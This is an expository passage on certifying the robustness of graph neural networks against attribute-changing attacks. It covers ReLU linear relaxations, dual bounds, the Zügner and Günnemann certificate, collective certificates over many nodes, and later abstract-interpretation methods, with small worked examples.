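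A graph network's robustness can be checked one node at a time. The node's margin for a wrong label is the true label's score minus the wrong label's score. If the margin stays positive for every wrong label under every allowed change, no allowed change can alter the node's prediction. A graph network computes the scores in layers, each of which combines a node's values with its neighbours' values. With two such layers, only the attributes of nodes up to two links away can affect the node's scores, so the calculation can leave out the rest of the graph.

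The difficulty is the function between the layers, h = max(0, a), called a ReLU. Here a is the input to one unit of the network, and h is its output. Suppose a can range from R to S over all allowed changes, with R < 0 < S. The relaxation lets h be any number in a triangle around the true function:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge a,\qquad h\le\frac{S\,(a-R)}{S-R}$$

If a can't change sign, h is always a or always 0, so the unit needs no relaxation. The relaxation also lets attributes take values between 0 and 1. The constraints and the margin are then all linear, so a linear program finds a lower bound on the worst margin.

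The dual is easiest to follow with a single layer of ReLUs. The margin is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the outputs h. Where the weight on h is positive, the adversary wants h to be small. Since h is at least 0 and at least a, it is at least ωa for any slope ω between 0 and 1. Where the weight is negative, the adversary wants h to be large, and the third constraint limits it. Substituting these limits for every h gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the attributes:

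$$\text{margin}\;\ge\;g_0+\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}\,\tilde x_{ij}$$

Let τ_ij be the amount by which switching attribute j on node i lowers this bound, or zero if switching it would raise the bound. The adversary picks the switches with the largest values, up to q per node and Q in total. The dual of that choice has a price ρ for every switch and an additional price η_i for switches on node i:

$$\min_{\rho,\,\eta\ge 0}\;Q\rho+q\sum_i\eta_i+\sum_{i,j}\max\big(0,\;\tau_{ij}-\rho-\eta_i\big)$$

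This is Globerson and Roweis's program for deleted features with a second level of dual variables. Suppose two switches on node A lower the bound by 3 and 2.8, and one on node B lowers it by 1. If the adversary can use at most q = 1 switch per node and Q = 2 in total, it can use only one of the switches on A, so the total damage is at most 3 + 1 = 4. Setting the dual variables to ρ = 1, η_A = 1.8 and η_B = 0 gives the same value, 2 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 4. Any slopes and dual variables give a valid bound, and solving the full dual finds the best ones. In a deeper network, the same substitution is applied backwards through the layers, much like backpropagation.

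Once the slopes are fixed, Zügner and Günnemann's relaxed problem has an integral optimum, meaning one with no fractional attributes, because the adversary then only has to rank the switches. They state that the relaxed problem always has such an optimum, but a small example (not from the published papers) shows that the linear program as a whole may not. An isolated page has one attribute, which is absent, and the adversary may add it. The network has two ReLUs with inputs x̃ − ½ and ½ − x̃, and the margin is the sum of their outputs minus ¼. With or without the attribute, one ReLU gives ½ and the other 0, so the margin is ¼ and the page is safe. If the attribute is half present, both ReLUs can give 0 and the margin is −¼. The relaxation therefore fails to certify the page only because it allows a fractional attribute.

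CACC's relaxation has the same weakness under a hard budget. In both cases the bound remains valid and only becomes looser. The methods differ in other ways:

| | CACC | Zügner and Günnemann |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Score linear in the weights, labels chosen jointly | Neural network, each label chosen from its own scores |
| Relaxed quantities | Attributes, labels and their products | Attributes and ReLU outputs |
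| What the bound covers | The loss of the whole network under one attack | The margin of one node |
| Exact case | Two labels and a price for each change | No ReLU can change sign |
| Training problem | Convex quadratic program | Not convex |

The training problem isn't convex because the bound multiplies weights from different layers, and because R and S also depend on the weights. But the bound has a gradient almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can raise it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes adding a robust hinge loss to the training loss to increase certified robustness. Zügner and Günnemann also include unlabelled nodes, which make up most of a typical graph in this field. They report that robust training increased robustness by up to a factor of four with little effect on accuracy, while they could certify only a few nodes after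 ordinary training.

### How many labels can one attack flip?

A certificate for a single node gives that node's adversary the whole budget. Counting the certified nodes in a graph therefore assumes that the adversary can use a different changed graph against each node. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, point out that this is far too pessimistic, because the adversary has to attack every node with the same graph. Adding up each node's own worst case gives

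$$\sum_n\;\min_{\tilde x\in\mathcal S}\;\mathbf 1[\text{label } n \text{ unchanged}]\;\;\le\;\;\min_{\tilde x\in\mathcal S}\;\sum_n\;\mathbf 1[\text{label } n \text{ unchanged}]$$

where each bracket counts 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if not. The left side is what separate certificates bound, and the right side is the number of labels that are safe from any single attack.

The right side is usually intractable to compute, so Schuchardt and colleagues bound it using the fact that a change affects only nearby nodes. Take the case where the adversary may only add attributes, up to D in total. Suppose that for each node n, some existing method guarantees the label against fewer than p_n additions. Let N(n) be the set of nodes whose attributes can affect node n, b_i the number of additions at node i, and f_n a variable that is 1 if label n might flip. The largest number of labels that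 might flip is then

$$\max_{b,\,f}\;\sum_n f_n\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_n f_n\le\sum_{i\in N(n)}b_i,\quad \sum_i b_i\le D,\quad f_n\in\{0,1\}$$

with whole numbers for b. Consider six nodes in three separate pairs. Each label depends on both nodes in its pair and is safe against one addition but not necessarily two. With a budget of three, separate certificates guarantee nothing, because an adversary could flip any given label with two additions. But three additions can put two into only one pair, so at most two labels flip and the other four are safe.

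Schuchardt and colleagues relax this integer program to a linear one, which is faster to solve and still gives a valid guarantee, though sometimes a weaker one. In the example, the adversary can put two additions into one pair and one into another, and each label then counts as half flipped. The linear program therefore gives three flipped labels instead of two, so it guarantees only three labels.

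On the citation graph Citeseer, the collective certificate increased the average number of certifiable attribute changes from 7 to 351. The gain depends on the graph being large and each label being affected by only a small part of it. If every node could affect every label, N(n) would be the whole graph and the program would certify the same labels as the separate certificates. The method is weaker against an adversary who can add links, because N(n) must then include every node that a new link could bring within reach.

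The program can also limit how many nodes the adversary controls, which suits a spammer with a fixed number of pages. But it counts changes without tracking which ones they are. If one label flips only when a page gains the word "casino" and another only when the same page gains "contact", the program treats a single addition as enough to flip both. The certificate also guarantees only that labels stay the same, not that they were correct.

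Schuchardt and colleagues describe their certificate as the first to explicitly model simultaneous attacks on several outputs. CACC's relaxed loss already does something similar for linear models by bounding the number of wrong labels under any single attack. The locality argument wouldn't help an AMN, because an AMN predicts its labels jointly, so a change can affect pages any number of links away.

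Later methods tighten the certificates for single nodes, which also improves the collective certificates built from them. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification that carries a set of possible values through each step of a calculation. The sets are polyhedra, so linear inequalities describe what each layer can output under attack. The method can also derive the collective robustness of a whole graph. Its operations are differentiable, so a network can train directly on its bounds.
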